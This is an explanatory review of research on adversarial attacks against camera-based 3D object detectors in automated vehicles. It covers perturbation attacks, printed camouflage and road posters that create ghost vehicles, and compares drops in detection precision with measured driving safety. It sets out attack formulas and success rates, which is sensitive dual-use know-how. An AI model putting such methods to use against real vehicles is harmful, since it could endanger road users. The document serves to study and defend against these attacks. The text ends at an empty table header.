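# Do Adversarial Attacks That Lower 3D Detection Precision Also Make Autonomous Vehicles Less Safe?

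## What do detection precision, an attack and driving safety mean here?

An adversarial attack on an automated vehicle's cameras is a deliberate change to what the cameras record, computed so that the neural network reading the images makes mistakes. Some attacks alter every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and others put a conspicuous printed pattern in view. The usual target is the 3D object detector, a network that outputs a 3D box with a position, size and heading for each road user it finds. Such attacks can sharply lower the detector's measured precision, but whether the vehicle then drives less safely is a separate question, which researchers were late to study. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reviewed the published attacks that hide road objects from a detector and found that all of them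 used only component-level evaluation, which judges the detector's output alone, rather than system-level evaluation, which judges how the whole vehicle drives.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

A classical automated vehicle runs separate programs in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control, each working on the output of the one before. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is an example. Its default detectors use LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance directly, but Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* also describes a camera-only set-up in which a detector called BEVDet uses images from six cameras. BEVDet gives every box a confidence score and drops those below 0.2.

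The remaining boxes go to the tracker, the software that links detections over successive frames. It compares each new box with the objects it is already following, updates the objects that match and starts new tracks for some of the unmatched boxes. It gives every tracked object an identity number and an estimated velocity, and sends out the list of objects ten times a second. Autoware's *Perception component design* adds an interpolator, which uses the tracks to keep an object on the list when a detector misses it for a short time. One bad frame therefore does not necessarily change the list that the rest of the vehicle uses.

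A prediction program then extends each track a few seconds into the future, in Autoware's case along the lanes of a stored map. The planner uses the tracked objects and their predicted movements to choose the path and speed of the ego vehicle, the one whose driving is being studied. Autoware's *Architecture design* lists both rule-based and learned planning. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the last step, control, as feedback. The controller compares the vehicle's actual motion with the plan and corrects the difference through steering, throttle and brake, and only then can a wrong box affect what happens on the road.

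*To New Beginnings* (2025) describes the same separation of detection, tracking and prediction in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving platform. Some newer systems use a single network trained to do most or all of the steps.

### How a detector gets depth from flat images

A stereo detector uses two cameras mounted side by side. The same point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and this shift, the disparity, is inversely proportional to the point's distance, so distant objects are hard to place. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *DSGN* that the disparities of objects 39 and 40 metres away differ by less than a quarter of a pixel on KITTI, a widely used set of road recordings from Karlsruhe. The difference between 9 and 10 metres is about seventeen times as large. Their detector lines up the features of the two images at a series of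 evenly spaced depths, learns at which depth they agree, and converts the result into a 3D grid in which it looks for objects. Li, Chen and Shen (2019), in *Stereo R-CNN based 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, start from the objects instead. Their network pairs the left and right outlines of each vehicle, estimates a rough 3D box from them, and then tries the box at nearer and farther positions, finally in steps of 5 centimetres, to find where the pixels of the two images match best.

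The views of six cameras pointing in all directions barely overlap, so disparity can't be used to find the depth of most of the scene. Detectors for such vehicles often merge the images into a bird's-eye view, a grid laid over the ground around the vehicle, and the difficulty is knowing how far away each pixel's content is. In *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020), the network outputs, for each pixel, a probability for each depth from 4 to 45 metres, in one-metre steps. It places a copy of the pixel's features at every depth, weights each copy by its probability, and adds up the copies that fall into each half-metre cell of the grid. BEVDet builds on this method. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a detector that works from the grid back to the images and makes no explicit depth estimate. For each cell, it takes points at several heights above the ground, uses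 the known camera positions to find where those points would appear in the images, and gathers the features there. It also uses the grid from the previous moment, which helps it estimate velocity and find half-hidden objects.

### How benchmarks score a detector

A benchmark scores a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn. KITTI's 3D benchmark, *Object Detection Evaluation*, measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the two boxes share divided by their combined volume. KITTI's rules in *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* require an IoU of 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist. If a predicted box is exactly the right size for a car 4 metres long but sits 0.71 metres too far forward or back, the IoU is (4 − 0.71) / (4 + 0.71), just under 0.7, and the detection counts as wrong. For a pedestrian 0.6 metres deep, the limit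 is 0.2 metres. The rules also sort objects into easy, moderate and hard by their height in the image, how much of them other things hide and how much the image edge cuts off. Researchers usually report a score for each level.

A detector can make three kinds of error. It can report an object that does not exist (a ghost object), fail to report a real one (a missed object), or find a real object but give its box the wrong position, size or heading. KITTI's scoring has no separate category for a misplaced box. If the predicted box overlaps the true box too little, it counts as a ghost and the real car counts as missed, even when a person would say the detector had found the right car in almost the right spot.

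Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on how confident a box must be before anyone counts it, so benchmarks sort the boxes by confidence and work down the list. Suppose that a scene contains five cars, A to E, and that the detector outputs five boxes:

| Confidence | What the box covers | Correct at IoU 0.7? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
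|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Car A, IoU 0.90 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Car B, IoU 0.85 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | Nothing (ghost object) | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | Car C, IoU 0.80 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.50 | Car D, 0.8 m too far away, IoU 0.67 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Car E gets no box. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.6. Above 0.6 it counts as zero, because the detector never finds more than three cars. So AP = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. KITTI samples the curve at 40 evenly spaced recall values, which gives the same result here. Mean AP (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes.

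In the example, deleting the ghost raises AP from 0.55 to 0.60. Moving the box for car D ten centimetres closer lifts its IoU just past 0.7 and raises AP to 0.72. The ten-centimetre shift therefore affects AP more than removing the ghost does, and AP would be the same whether the ghost appeared in the ego vehicle's lane or on the pavement. Some other measures do weight objects by their relevance to safety. AP also covers the whole range of confidence levels, whereas a vehicle has to drive with one cut-off. With a confidence cut-off of 0.7, the detector in the example would output only cars A and B and the ghost.

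The nuScenes benchmark, which has 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by distance instead of overlap. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) accept a box if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground plane. They compute AP for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and average the results. One reason for using distance was that a pedestrian or bicycle takes up so little ground that a small error in position brings the IoU to zero, which made camera-based detectors hard to compare. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses the same protocol and explains it as a way to separate finding an object from estimating its exact extent. In the worked example, car D's box fails at 0.5 metres and passes at the other three limits. If the boxes for A, B and C pass at all four, AP becomes (0.55 + 3 × 0.72) / 4,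 or about 0.68. This calculation ignores a nuScenes rule that discards the parts of the curve where recall or precision is below 10%.

Caesar and colleagues also measure how good the matched boxes are, through five average errors: position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines these with mAP:

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

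Half of the score thus comes from finding objects and half from describing them well. In the original results, PointPillars, which uses LiDAR, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images, had almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%), but PointPillars reached an NDS of 45.3% against 38.4% for MonoDIS. Velocity error accounts for about the whole gap, since the differences in the other four errors nearly cancel out. MonoDIS misjudged speed by 1.55 metres per second on average, which earns nothing under the formula, while PointPillars was off by 0.32. A wrong speed estimate can matter as much for planning as a wrong position, but AP alone does not measure speed.

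### The two attacks

A perturbation attack makes a very small change to every pixel. The common method is projected gradient descent, which Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, apply in essentially this form:

δₙ₊₁ = clip( δₙ + α · sign( ∇L( O(I + δₙ), b ) ) )

I is the camera image, δₙ is the change to it after n steps, O is the detector and b is the set of true boxes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from the truth. The attacker raises the loss, which engineers lower when they train a detector. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, plus or minus, so every pixel moves by the same small step α. The clip function cuts back any total change larger than a limit ε, which keeps the picture looking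 normal to a person. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) used a version of this method on stereo images, with one to four steps and a total change of 0.4 to 4 units of pixel value. If those values were on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the largest change was under 2% of the range.

The loss an attack raises affects which errors the detector makes. Xie and colleagues ran some attacks that raised the loss for an object's class, so that the detector would mistake a car for something else. Others raised the loss for position, heading and velocity.

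A patch attack leaves most of the image alone and makes a large change in one small area. The attacker has to find a single pattern that works in many situations, so the calculation is an average. For the patch p that Zhang and colleagues trained, it is:

p = arg min E[ L( O( I with p at position x, rotated by τ ), b′ ) ]

E stands for the average over many scenes I, positions x and rotations τ, and arg min means the patch for which this average is lowest. The true boxes are replaced by b′, a set of false boxes that the attacker wants the detector to output. The patch is therefore meant to make the detector report particular objects that don't exist, whereas the perturbation attack can move the output away from the true boxes in any direction. With stereo cameras, the patch must also appear in the two images with a disparity that a real object could have. Other patches are meant to hide objects.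 Those that Wang and colleagues tested are placed on STOP signs to make the detector miss the sign. Studies of this kind usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or frames in which the intended detection error occurs.

As written, both formulas assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the detector's structure and learned weights and can therefore compute the gradient. For the perturbation attack, the attacker must also get inside the vehicle's systems and alter each image between the camera and the detector. Each image needs a fresh calculation, which requires the true boxes in that frame. Xie and colleagues concede that this is hard to do on a real road, and value the method partly for what it reveals about detectors. An attacker can compute a patch in advance, print it and leave it at the roadside without touching the vehicle. Xie and colleagues also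 tested the black-box case, in which the attacker has no knowledge of the model, using a universal patch that they trained on a wide range of images and then applied to new ones.

### What counts as less safe

The plainest loss of safety is a collision. Zhang and colleagues count physical contact between objects, and they add a second failure, a scenario in which the planner finds no path at all. Their success rate is the share of scenarios with a path, and their collision rate is the share of those paths that end in a collision. Together these give the safe driving rate:

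safe driving rate = success rate × (1 − collision rate)

Suppose the planner finds a path in 540 of 600 scenarios, and 27 of those paths lead to a collision. The success rate is 90%, the collision rate is 5% and the safe driving rate is 85.5%. If an attack puts ghost objects across the road, and the planner fails to find a path in 100 more scenarios while the collision rate stays at 5%, the safe driving rate falls to just under 70%, even though collisions drop from 27 to 22. How bad this is depends on what a vehicle does when it has no path. Zhang and colleagues class failure to find a path as a fatal risk, along with collisions, which seems right for a vehicle at speed in dense traffic but too harsh for one that can slow down and stop.

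A vehicle can also break a traffic rule without hitting anyone. Wang and colleagues measure the share of runs in which the vehicle passes the stop line at a STOP sign. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) uses the CARLA driving simulator's Driving Score, which combines the share of the route completed with an infraction score for collisions and violations. It reports the number of collisions separately, because a vehicle that drives badly and one that drives safely but gets stuck can get similar Driving Scores.

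Needless hard braking is easier to overlook. A ghost object in the lane may make the ego vehicle brake sharply on a clear road, which puts its passengers and whoever is driving behind at risk even if it hits nothing and breaks no rule. The safe driving rate doesn't count this as unsafe if the planner finds a collision-free path. A collision count includes it only if the test has a vehicle close behind that fails to stop in time.

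### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing uses recorded data, so the next image is the same whether or not the software decides to brake. In closed-loop testing, on a track or more often in a simulator, each action changes what the cameras see next. A common open-loop score for planners is the distance between the planned path and the path the recorded vehicle took. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that such scores are easy to compute and reproduce but often fail to measure collision avoidance, rule-keeping and recovery from the system's own mistakes. Open-loop tests persist partly because they are faster to run. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute detection scores from logged data, but three days of computing to drive one detector through their closed-loop routes.

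The distinction matters for attacks because an error in a closed loop can shrink or grow. A detector that misses a stationary car at 40 metres can still detect it at 35, perhaps early enough for the vehicle to brake gently. But a vehicle that swerves around an object that isn't there ends up in a position that no recording contains, and its next error starts from there. Zhang and colleagues fed the detector's boxes to a planner and checked the planned path for collisions, but they used KITTI recordings, so the path never changed a later image. Wang and colleagues had a simulated vehicle drive up to the STOP sign in a closed loop, with a tracker, a planner and a controller running.

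## How far do attacks lower the precision of camera-based 3D detectors?

In published tests, perturbation attacks have cut mean average precision (mAP) from about 30% to under 5%, and patterns on a single object have made a detector miss that object in more than 80% of test cases. But these tests cover the detector alone, not the whole vehicle, and their measures differ, so a bigger number does not always mean a more damaging attack.

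### Hiding a single object

The newest attacks target one object at a time. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted a computer-generated traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and changed its colours, and in some tests its shape, to make detectors miss it. They had white-box access to the camera-only detector BEVFormer and to BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, which combine cameras with LiDAR. BEVFormer reuses its bird's-eye-view grid from earlier frames, so traces of a cone can remain in the grid even if the attack hides it in the current image. The attack therefore also puts the same altered cone into the earlier frames and computes the gradient through all of them.

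The main measure is the detector's highest confidence in any cone box within 1 metre of the inserted cone. For BEVFormer, changing only the cone's colours lowered this confidence from 0.79 to 0.10 on average. An attack counts as successful if it lowers the confidence from at least 0.3 to below 0.3, which happened in about 85% of cases. The success rate fell to 71% when the earlier frames showed the unaltered cone. Changing only the colours also worked every time on DeepInteraction, but only 23% of the time on BEVFusion, which depends more on LiDAR to find the cone. Moving parts of the cone's surface by up to 10 centimetres raised the BEVFusion rate to 81%.

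The effect on BEVFormer depended heavily on the viewpoint. Cui and colleagues optimised a cone for several angles at 6.5 metres. BEVFormer's confidence in detecting it was 0.07 at that distance but 0.60 at 10 metres, so an approaching vehicle might well detect the cone at first and lose it closer in. The study can't show whether this would happen, because it used edited recordings rather than a printed cone and didn't measure driving.

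In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered an entire car in a computed pattern they call BEVCA. In the CARLA simulator, the pattern lowered the AP of BEVFormer's base version for that car from 61.8% to 19.1%. They computed the pattern for this version only, but it also lowered the AP of four others. The largest of those drops was from 72.1% to 28.5%, and the smallest was from 51.4% to 38.1%.

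How the attacker computes the pattern matters as much as the share of the car it covers. Five earlier full-car camouflages, designed against 2D detectors, left the base version's AP at 55.9% or higher. When Lyu and colleagues optimised their own pattern to lower the detector's confidence scores, AP fell only to 56.4%. The large drop came when they instead targeted the part of the bird's-eye-view grid around the car, about 3% of the whole grid. A detector that withstands one published attack may therefore fail badly under another.

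They also printed the pattern, stuck it on a full-size Audi and recorded the car with a six-camera rig. BEVFormer's base version failed to find the camouflaged car in 50% of the cases where it had found the car in its normal paint. The rate was 47% for BEVFormer's small version, and 64% and 42% for two versions of BEVDet. A detector counted as finding the car if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size fails that test if it sits more than 1.5 metres too far forward or back. The examples from the simulator include both misplaced boxes and cars with no box at all, and the attack's success rate does not separate the two. Retraining on 500 camouflaged samples brought the AP of BEVFormer's base version back to 61.5%, but the smallest version recovered only to 41.6%. Lyu and colleagues did not measure driving outcomes either.

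### Creating ghost vehicles

An attacker needs access to a car to hide it from a detector, but anyone can lay a poster on a road. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) present AdvRoad, a method for making posters that resemble the road surface but cause a detector to report a vehicle. They digitally inserted two posters, each 2 by 4 metres, into each of 1,000 nuScenes frames, 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the ego vehicle. An attempt succeeded if the detector output a box within a set distance of the poster's centre. For comparison, they tried posters showing a photograph of a real vehicle.

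| Detector and its image network | AdvRoad, box within 2 m | AdvRoad, box within 0.5 m | Vehicle photograph, box within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 62.6% | 23.3% | 30.4% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 60.2% | 28.8% | 25.7% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 49.1% | 17.7% | 45.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 39.1% | 15.7% | 23.4% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 44.5% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 37.3% | 8.9% | 20.9% |

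With no poster, the rate within 2 metres was at most 1.5%, so the posters cause the ghosts. But for one version of BEVDet4D, which adds earlier frames to BEVDet, a plain photograph worked almost as well as the computed poster.

The 62.6% success rate is for posters that the software refined for each individual frame, in 30 rounds of optimisation. Posters taken straight from the generator, without this refinement, succeeded in 23.4% of attempts on the same detector. An attacker could tailor a poster to a chosen stretch of road, but not to each frame that a passing vehicle records. Against detectors other than the one used to compute them, the posters' success rate fell as low as 2.4%.

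In a physical test, Wang, He and colleagues printed one poster and used a detector they had trained for their own camera. The detector reported a ghost in 49% of cases in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. An older poster, not designed to look like a road, had done better in the digital tests, with 91% on BEVDet with ResNet50, but it was much easier to defend against. After a little retraining on such posters, the detectors reported ghosts less than 2% of the time, compared with about 20% for AdvRoad.

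Wang, He and colleagues call error rates above 40% catastrophic, because an object that suddenly appears within 10 metres can trigger emergency braking. They did not test this, and they note that driving software is likely to ignore an object that appears in only one or two frames.

### Changing every pixel

Perturbation attacks lower mAP the most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, used nuScenes to test three of them on FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which detect objects from single camera images. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 5 units, about 2% of the usual range. The fast gradient sign method took one step, projected gradient descent took ten, and the Carlini–Wagner attack optimised a different loss.

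| Attack | FCOS3D mAP | FCOS3D NDS | PGD-Det mAP | PGD-Det NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 37.7% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 8.3% | 21.4% | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 3.9% | 18.7% | 19.6% | 31.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.6% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 8.3% |

NDS falls less steeply than mAP because half of it depends on how well the detector describes the objects it still finds. Calculated back from the NDS formula, the five quality terms for FCOS3D add up to 2.28 without an attack and 1.68 under projected gradient descent, but only 0.59 under Carlini–Wagner, so the boxes that remain under that attack are also poor.

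Ten steps of projected gradient descent should do at least as much damage as a single step, but PGD-Det kept more than twice as much mAP under the ten-step attack as under the single-step one. The most likely explanation is that the attack's settings were poorly suited to this detector. Xie and colleagues used the same limit of 5 and ten steps of a version that adjusts its own step size, and they reduced PGD-Det's mAP to 5.4%, although on a smaller set of images. A detector's mAP under attack is therefore only an upper limit on what it would keep against a more skilful attacker.

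Precision can fall this far without an attacker. Li, Liu and colleagues also added artificial snow to the images, at randomly chosen strengths, and mAP fell to 2.1% for FCOS3D and 3.5% for PGD-Det. Gaussian noise, one of three kinds of random pixel noise they tried, lowered mAP below 5% for both detectors.

Unusually, their study also reports collisions, but those come from a separate experiment in CARLA. That experiment used other vehicles, trained by a learning algorithm to get in the ego vehicle's way, rather than perturbation attacks. The collision rates therefore can't show how the loss of mAP would affect driving.

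### What earlier work had established

Xie and colleagues showed by 2023 that the weakness was general. They ran the same perturbation and patch attacks on 17 configurations of camera-based detectors. Clean mAP ranged from 13% to 42%, and under attack every configuration fell to between 6% and 12%, averaged over attack types and strengths. The clean scores come from the full nuScenes validation set and the attacked scores from a small subset, so the drops are only approximate.

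A detector's precision on clean images did not predict its precision under attack. BEVFormer's base version had the highest clean mAP, 41.7%, but fell to 8.5%, while DETR3D, which makes no explicit depth estimate, fell from 34.7% to 10.8%. Perturbation attacks generally lowered precision more than patches did, and attacks on an object's class lowered it more than attacks on its position. Detectors that use a bird's-eye view had no clear advantage against attacks on class, but they were more robust to attacks on position.

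Using earlier frames can help a detector under attack if those frames are clean, but can hurt slightly if they are attacked too. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame, a version of the detector BEVDepth that also used a clean earlier frame had an NDS of 21.4%, against 14.9% for the single-frame version. When they attacked every frame, BEVFormer's base version scored 14.5% with past frames and 15.9% without them. The *AdvMTO* results for BEVFormer, with clean and altered histories, are consistent with this.

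In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) pasted a computer-generated car into nuScenes images, with a texture meant to lower a detector's confidence in every object in the scene. BEVDet's mAP fell from 30.7% to 13.2%. The same car with ordinary paint lowered it to 23.4%, so about two-fifths of the loss had nothing to do with the adversarial pattern. The pasted car covered real objects, and because the annotations did not include it, a correct box around it counted as a false positive.

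Li, Liu and colleagues found an even stronger effect of this kind with YOLOv5, an ordinary 2D detector, in CARLA. A patch of random noise on a car cut the detector's AP from 99.8% to 24.3%, and a computed patch lowered it only 7.8 points further, to 16.5%. If a study reports only the scores before and after an attack, readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from the computed pattern and how much from having any patch on the car. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Li, Lian and Chen measured a driving outcome.

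### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

Five of these studies attacked some version of BEVFormer, and their results look very different:

| Study | What the attack changes | What the number counts | Result for BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Colours of one cone | Confidence in that cone | 0.79 to 0.10 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Surface of one simulated car | AP for that car | 61.8% to 19.1% |
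| Wang, He and colleagues | A poster on the road | Share of posters with a box within 2 m | 37.3% or 44.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | All pixels, or patches on objects | mAP over all objects | 41.7% to 8.5% |
| Li, Lian and Chen | One added car | mAP over all objects | 41.7% to 23.8% |

An attack can have a high success rate against one object but barely change AP over all objects. Suppose a test set contains 20 cars, one of them directly ahead of the ego vehicle, and a detector finds all 20 without reporting any ghosts. AP is 100%. An attack that hides only the car ahead has a success rate of 100% but lowers AP only to 95%. If the attack instead creates a ghost in that spot, its success rate is again 100%, and AP does not change as long as the ghost's confidence is lower than that of every real car.

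Even two success rates may not be comparable. Cui and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues count only objects that the detector found before the attack, whereas Wang, He and colleagues count every poster. For BEVFormer with ResNet50, tightening the permitted distance from 2 metres to 0.5 metres lowers their success rate from 44.5% to 8.2%, with the same posters and the same boxes. The AdvRoad tests accept any box with a confidence above 0.1, but Autoware's camera-only set-up discards BEVDet's boxes below 0.2, so some of the ghosts counted as successes would never reach its tracker.

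Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the data, the cut-off and the attacker's access stay the same. The AdvRoad tests are reasonable evidence that BEVDet is more prone to these ghosts than BEVFormer, but the cone attack's 85% figure is not good evidence that it is twice as dangerous as the posters.

### How many studies measured driving

The lack of driving results is typical of the field. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of automated vehicles, most of them from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. It counted an evaluation as system-level only if it involved the full driving software and closed-loop control, on a real vehicle or in simulation. Some papers covered several components, which gave 63 entries. Of these, 25.4% included a system-level evaluation, and the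 rest evaluated only the component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share with a system-level evaluation was 7.4%, whereas in security research on drones every attack paper included one.

The survey excluded purely digital attacks whose papers gave no reason to think they were feasible on a vehicle. Many perturbation attacks fall into that group, so the system-level share of all published attacks was probably even lower.

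A newer count covers papers up to January 2024. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) began with 9,748 search results, read 50 papers in full and kept 21 that attacked a deep-learning component and reported a failure of the whole vehicle. The proportion kept, 21 out of 50, is not comparable with the 25.4%, because the 50 were already the most promising candidates. The 21 also include attacks on drones, lane-keeping and traffic-light recognition, so fewer than 21 concern cameras detecting other road users.

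In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked the stereo detectors DSGN and Stereo R-CNN and reported both precision and collisions under the same attacks. Their experiment was open-loop, so it would not count as system-level under the survey's definition.

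## What happened when precision and safety were measured under the same attacks?

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that one attack reduced a detector's average precision (AP) to nearly zero, yet the vehicle drove almost as safely as before. Another attack lowered a second detector's AP by less than 9 points but cut its safe driving rate from 95% to 55%. They called the two effects "decoupled", and their results show that the size of a loss in AP is a poor guide to the loss of safety. However, the second attack reduced the safe driving rate mainly by leaving the planner without a path, not by causing collisions. If only collisions count, the first attack was more dangerous.

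### From two images to a driving score

Zhang and colleagues ran 600 KITTI scenarios through the stereo detectors DSGN and Stereo R-CNN for every attack setting. Each scenario starts from one pair of images, which the detector turns into boxes. Two other networks supply information that a planner needs but the boxes don't contain: which objects are moving and what speeds suit the road.

The first network labels each detected object as moving or static. Two people marked the moving objects in 600 scenes from KITTI's raw recordings by checking the frames before and after each scene, and their labels agreed throughout. The network trained on 500 of these scenes and was 98.3% accurate on the other 100. The second network classifies the road as a street or a highway, and it classified 106 of 112 test scenes correctly. This classification sets the range of speeds and steering angles that the planner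 can use. The software then gives every moving vehicle, including the ego vehicle, a random starting speed of 22 to 29 km/h on a street or 40 to 47 km/h on a highway. The highway range comes from the 50 km/h limit in German towns, so these are not motorway speeds.

The planner comes from CommonRoad, a collection of software and test scenarios for motion planning. Irani Liu and Althoff (2021), in *Search-based Motion Planning with Motion Primitives*, explain how its built-in planners work. They assemble a path from short pieces of driving that a real vehicle could carry out, each lasting half a second in their guide. Two pieces fit together only if the speed and steering angle match at the join. From the vehicle's starting state, the search grows a tree of possible continuations. Zhang and colleagues used the A* algorithm, which always extends the most promising branch, the one with the lowest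 value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the path up to point n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The goal was an area 15 metres ahead, in the ego vehicle's own lane or the lane to its left or right. At a constant speed, the vehicle would cover that distance in about 1.1 to 2.5 seconds. The planner attempted all three manoeuvres in each scenario, for a total of 1,800 attempts for each detector and attack setting.

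Zhang and colleagues then calculated three rates. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which the planner found a path, the collision rate is the share of those paths that led to a collision, and the safe driving rate is the share of all scenarios in which the planner found a path that avoided a collision. When DSGN was not under attack and the ego vehicle kept its lane, the success rate was 96.5% and the collision rate was 0.7%, so the safe driving rate was 0.993 × 96.5%, or 95.8%.

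Even a perfect detector would not bring the safe driving rate to 100%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planner the true boxes from KITTI's annotations, the rate was 89.7% for a change to the left lane, 98.0% for keeping the lane and 85.2% for a change to the right lane. On clean images, DSGN came within 2.2 points of these rates and Stereo R-CNN within 3.1 points.

### A collapse in precision with little change in driving

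The perturbation attack ran for one to four steps. Each step changed every pixel by 0.4 units in the weaker version and by 1 unit in the stronger one.

One step of the weaker attack lowered DSGN's average precision (AP) on KITTI from 70.94% to 21.99% for easy objects, from 52.98% to 14.45% for moderate ones and from 47.29% to 13.96% for hard ones. After three steps, AP was close to zero. The safe driving rate barely changed. After one step, it stayed at 87.7% for left lane changes, rose from 95.8% to 96.0% for lane keeping and fell from 83.0% to 82.2% for right lane changes. Four steps of the stronger attack lowered each of these rates by at most 3.3 percentage points.

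Stereo R-CNN did worse than DSGN. Its AP also fell sharply, although Zhang and colleagues show this only in a graph, and four steps of the stronger attack lowered its safe driving rate by 7.8 to 9.1 points, depending on the manoeuvre. They summarise the perturbation results as showing "little influence" on driving, which fairly describes DSGN's safe driving rate but not Stereo R-CNN's.

### A small loss of precision that left the planner without a path

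Zhang and colleagues trained a separate patch for each detector and pasted it digitally into both camera views. The patch had a radius of at most 38 pixels, so it covered at most about 1% of a KITTI image. They tested random placement anywhere in the image and targeted placement, which was random within the part of the image that matched the planned manoeuvre, such as the right-hand part for a change to the right lane.

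For Stereo R-CNN with the vehicle keeping its lane, the targeted patch lowered AP on easy objects from 56.47% to 47.82%. AP fell by only 3.0 points on moderate objects and 2.1 points on hard objects, but the safe driving rate fell by 40.6 points.

| Detector and attack | AP, easy objects | Safe driving rate, left | Safe driving rate, keeping lane | Safe driving rate, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
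| DSGN, none | 70.9% | 87.7% | 95.8% | 83.0% |
| DSGN, strongest perturbation | near 0 | 86.4% | 95.6% | 79.7% |
| DSGN, targeted patch | 64.9–65.7% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, none | 56.5% | 87.0% | 95.3% | 82.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN, strongest perturbation | large drop, shown only in a graph | 79.2% | 87.4% | 73.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, targeted patch | 47.8–50.1% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 71.2% |

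The best evidence that similar losses in AP can affect driving safety differently comes from comparing the two detectors under the targeted patch. With the vehicle keeping its lane, DSGN lost 6.0 points of AP and Stereo R-CNN lost 8.7, but the safe driving rate didn't change with DSGN and fell by more than two-fifths with Stereo R-CNN. Because both detectors faced the same type of attack, this comparison doesn't depend on whether a patch of a given size is as strong as a perturbation of a given size, which has no clear answer.

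Zhang and colleagues think DSGN resisted the attacks because it uses spatial pyramid pooling, which summarises image features over regions of several sizes and combines the results. They pasted a patch onto an image of random noise and followed its effect through the layers of both networks. In Stereo R-CNN, the disturbance spread over nearly the whole central area they examined. In DSGN, it shrank back to the size of the patch after the pooling. This fits their explanation, but the two networks differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test whether removing the pooling from DSGN or adding it to Stereo R-CNN changed the driving results.

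The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. Zhang and colleagues split the random placements for Stereo R-CNN by whether they happened to match the planned manoeuvre. With no attack, the planner found a path in 90.4% of cases. Under attack, it found one in 76.2% of cases when the placement matched and 91.6% when it didn't. A patch away from the intended lane therefore did no measurable harm, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to where the ghosts appear.

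These figures for random placement are inconsistent with another of their tables, which gives success rates under random patches of 70.3%, 81.2% and 68.7% for the three manoeuvres. Those rates average 73.4%, but an average over all random placements should lie between 76.2% and 91.6%. At least one set of figures must be wrong, or the two sets must come from different runs. The results for the targeted patch are consistent, since the three manoeuvres average 71.9%, the same figure that Zhang and colleagues give for all targeted patches together.

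### Failed plans are not crashes

The targeted patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's lane-keeping success rate from 96.4% to 57.5%. This drop of 38.9 points, which reflects scenarios where the planner found no path, accounts for about 96% of the 40.6-point fall in safe driving.

The published collision rates make it hard to see how many crashes each attack caused, because they count only scenarios with a path. Multiplying the success rate by the collision rate solves this, since the result is the share of all scenarios that end in a collision. Zhang and colleagues do not report that share, but it follows from their tables:

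| Collisions per 100 scenarios (calculated) | Left | Keeping lane | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
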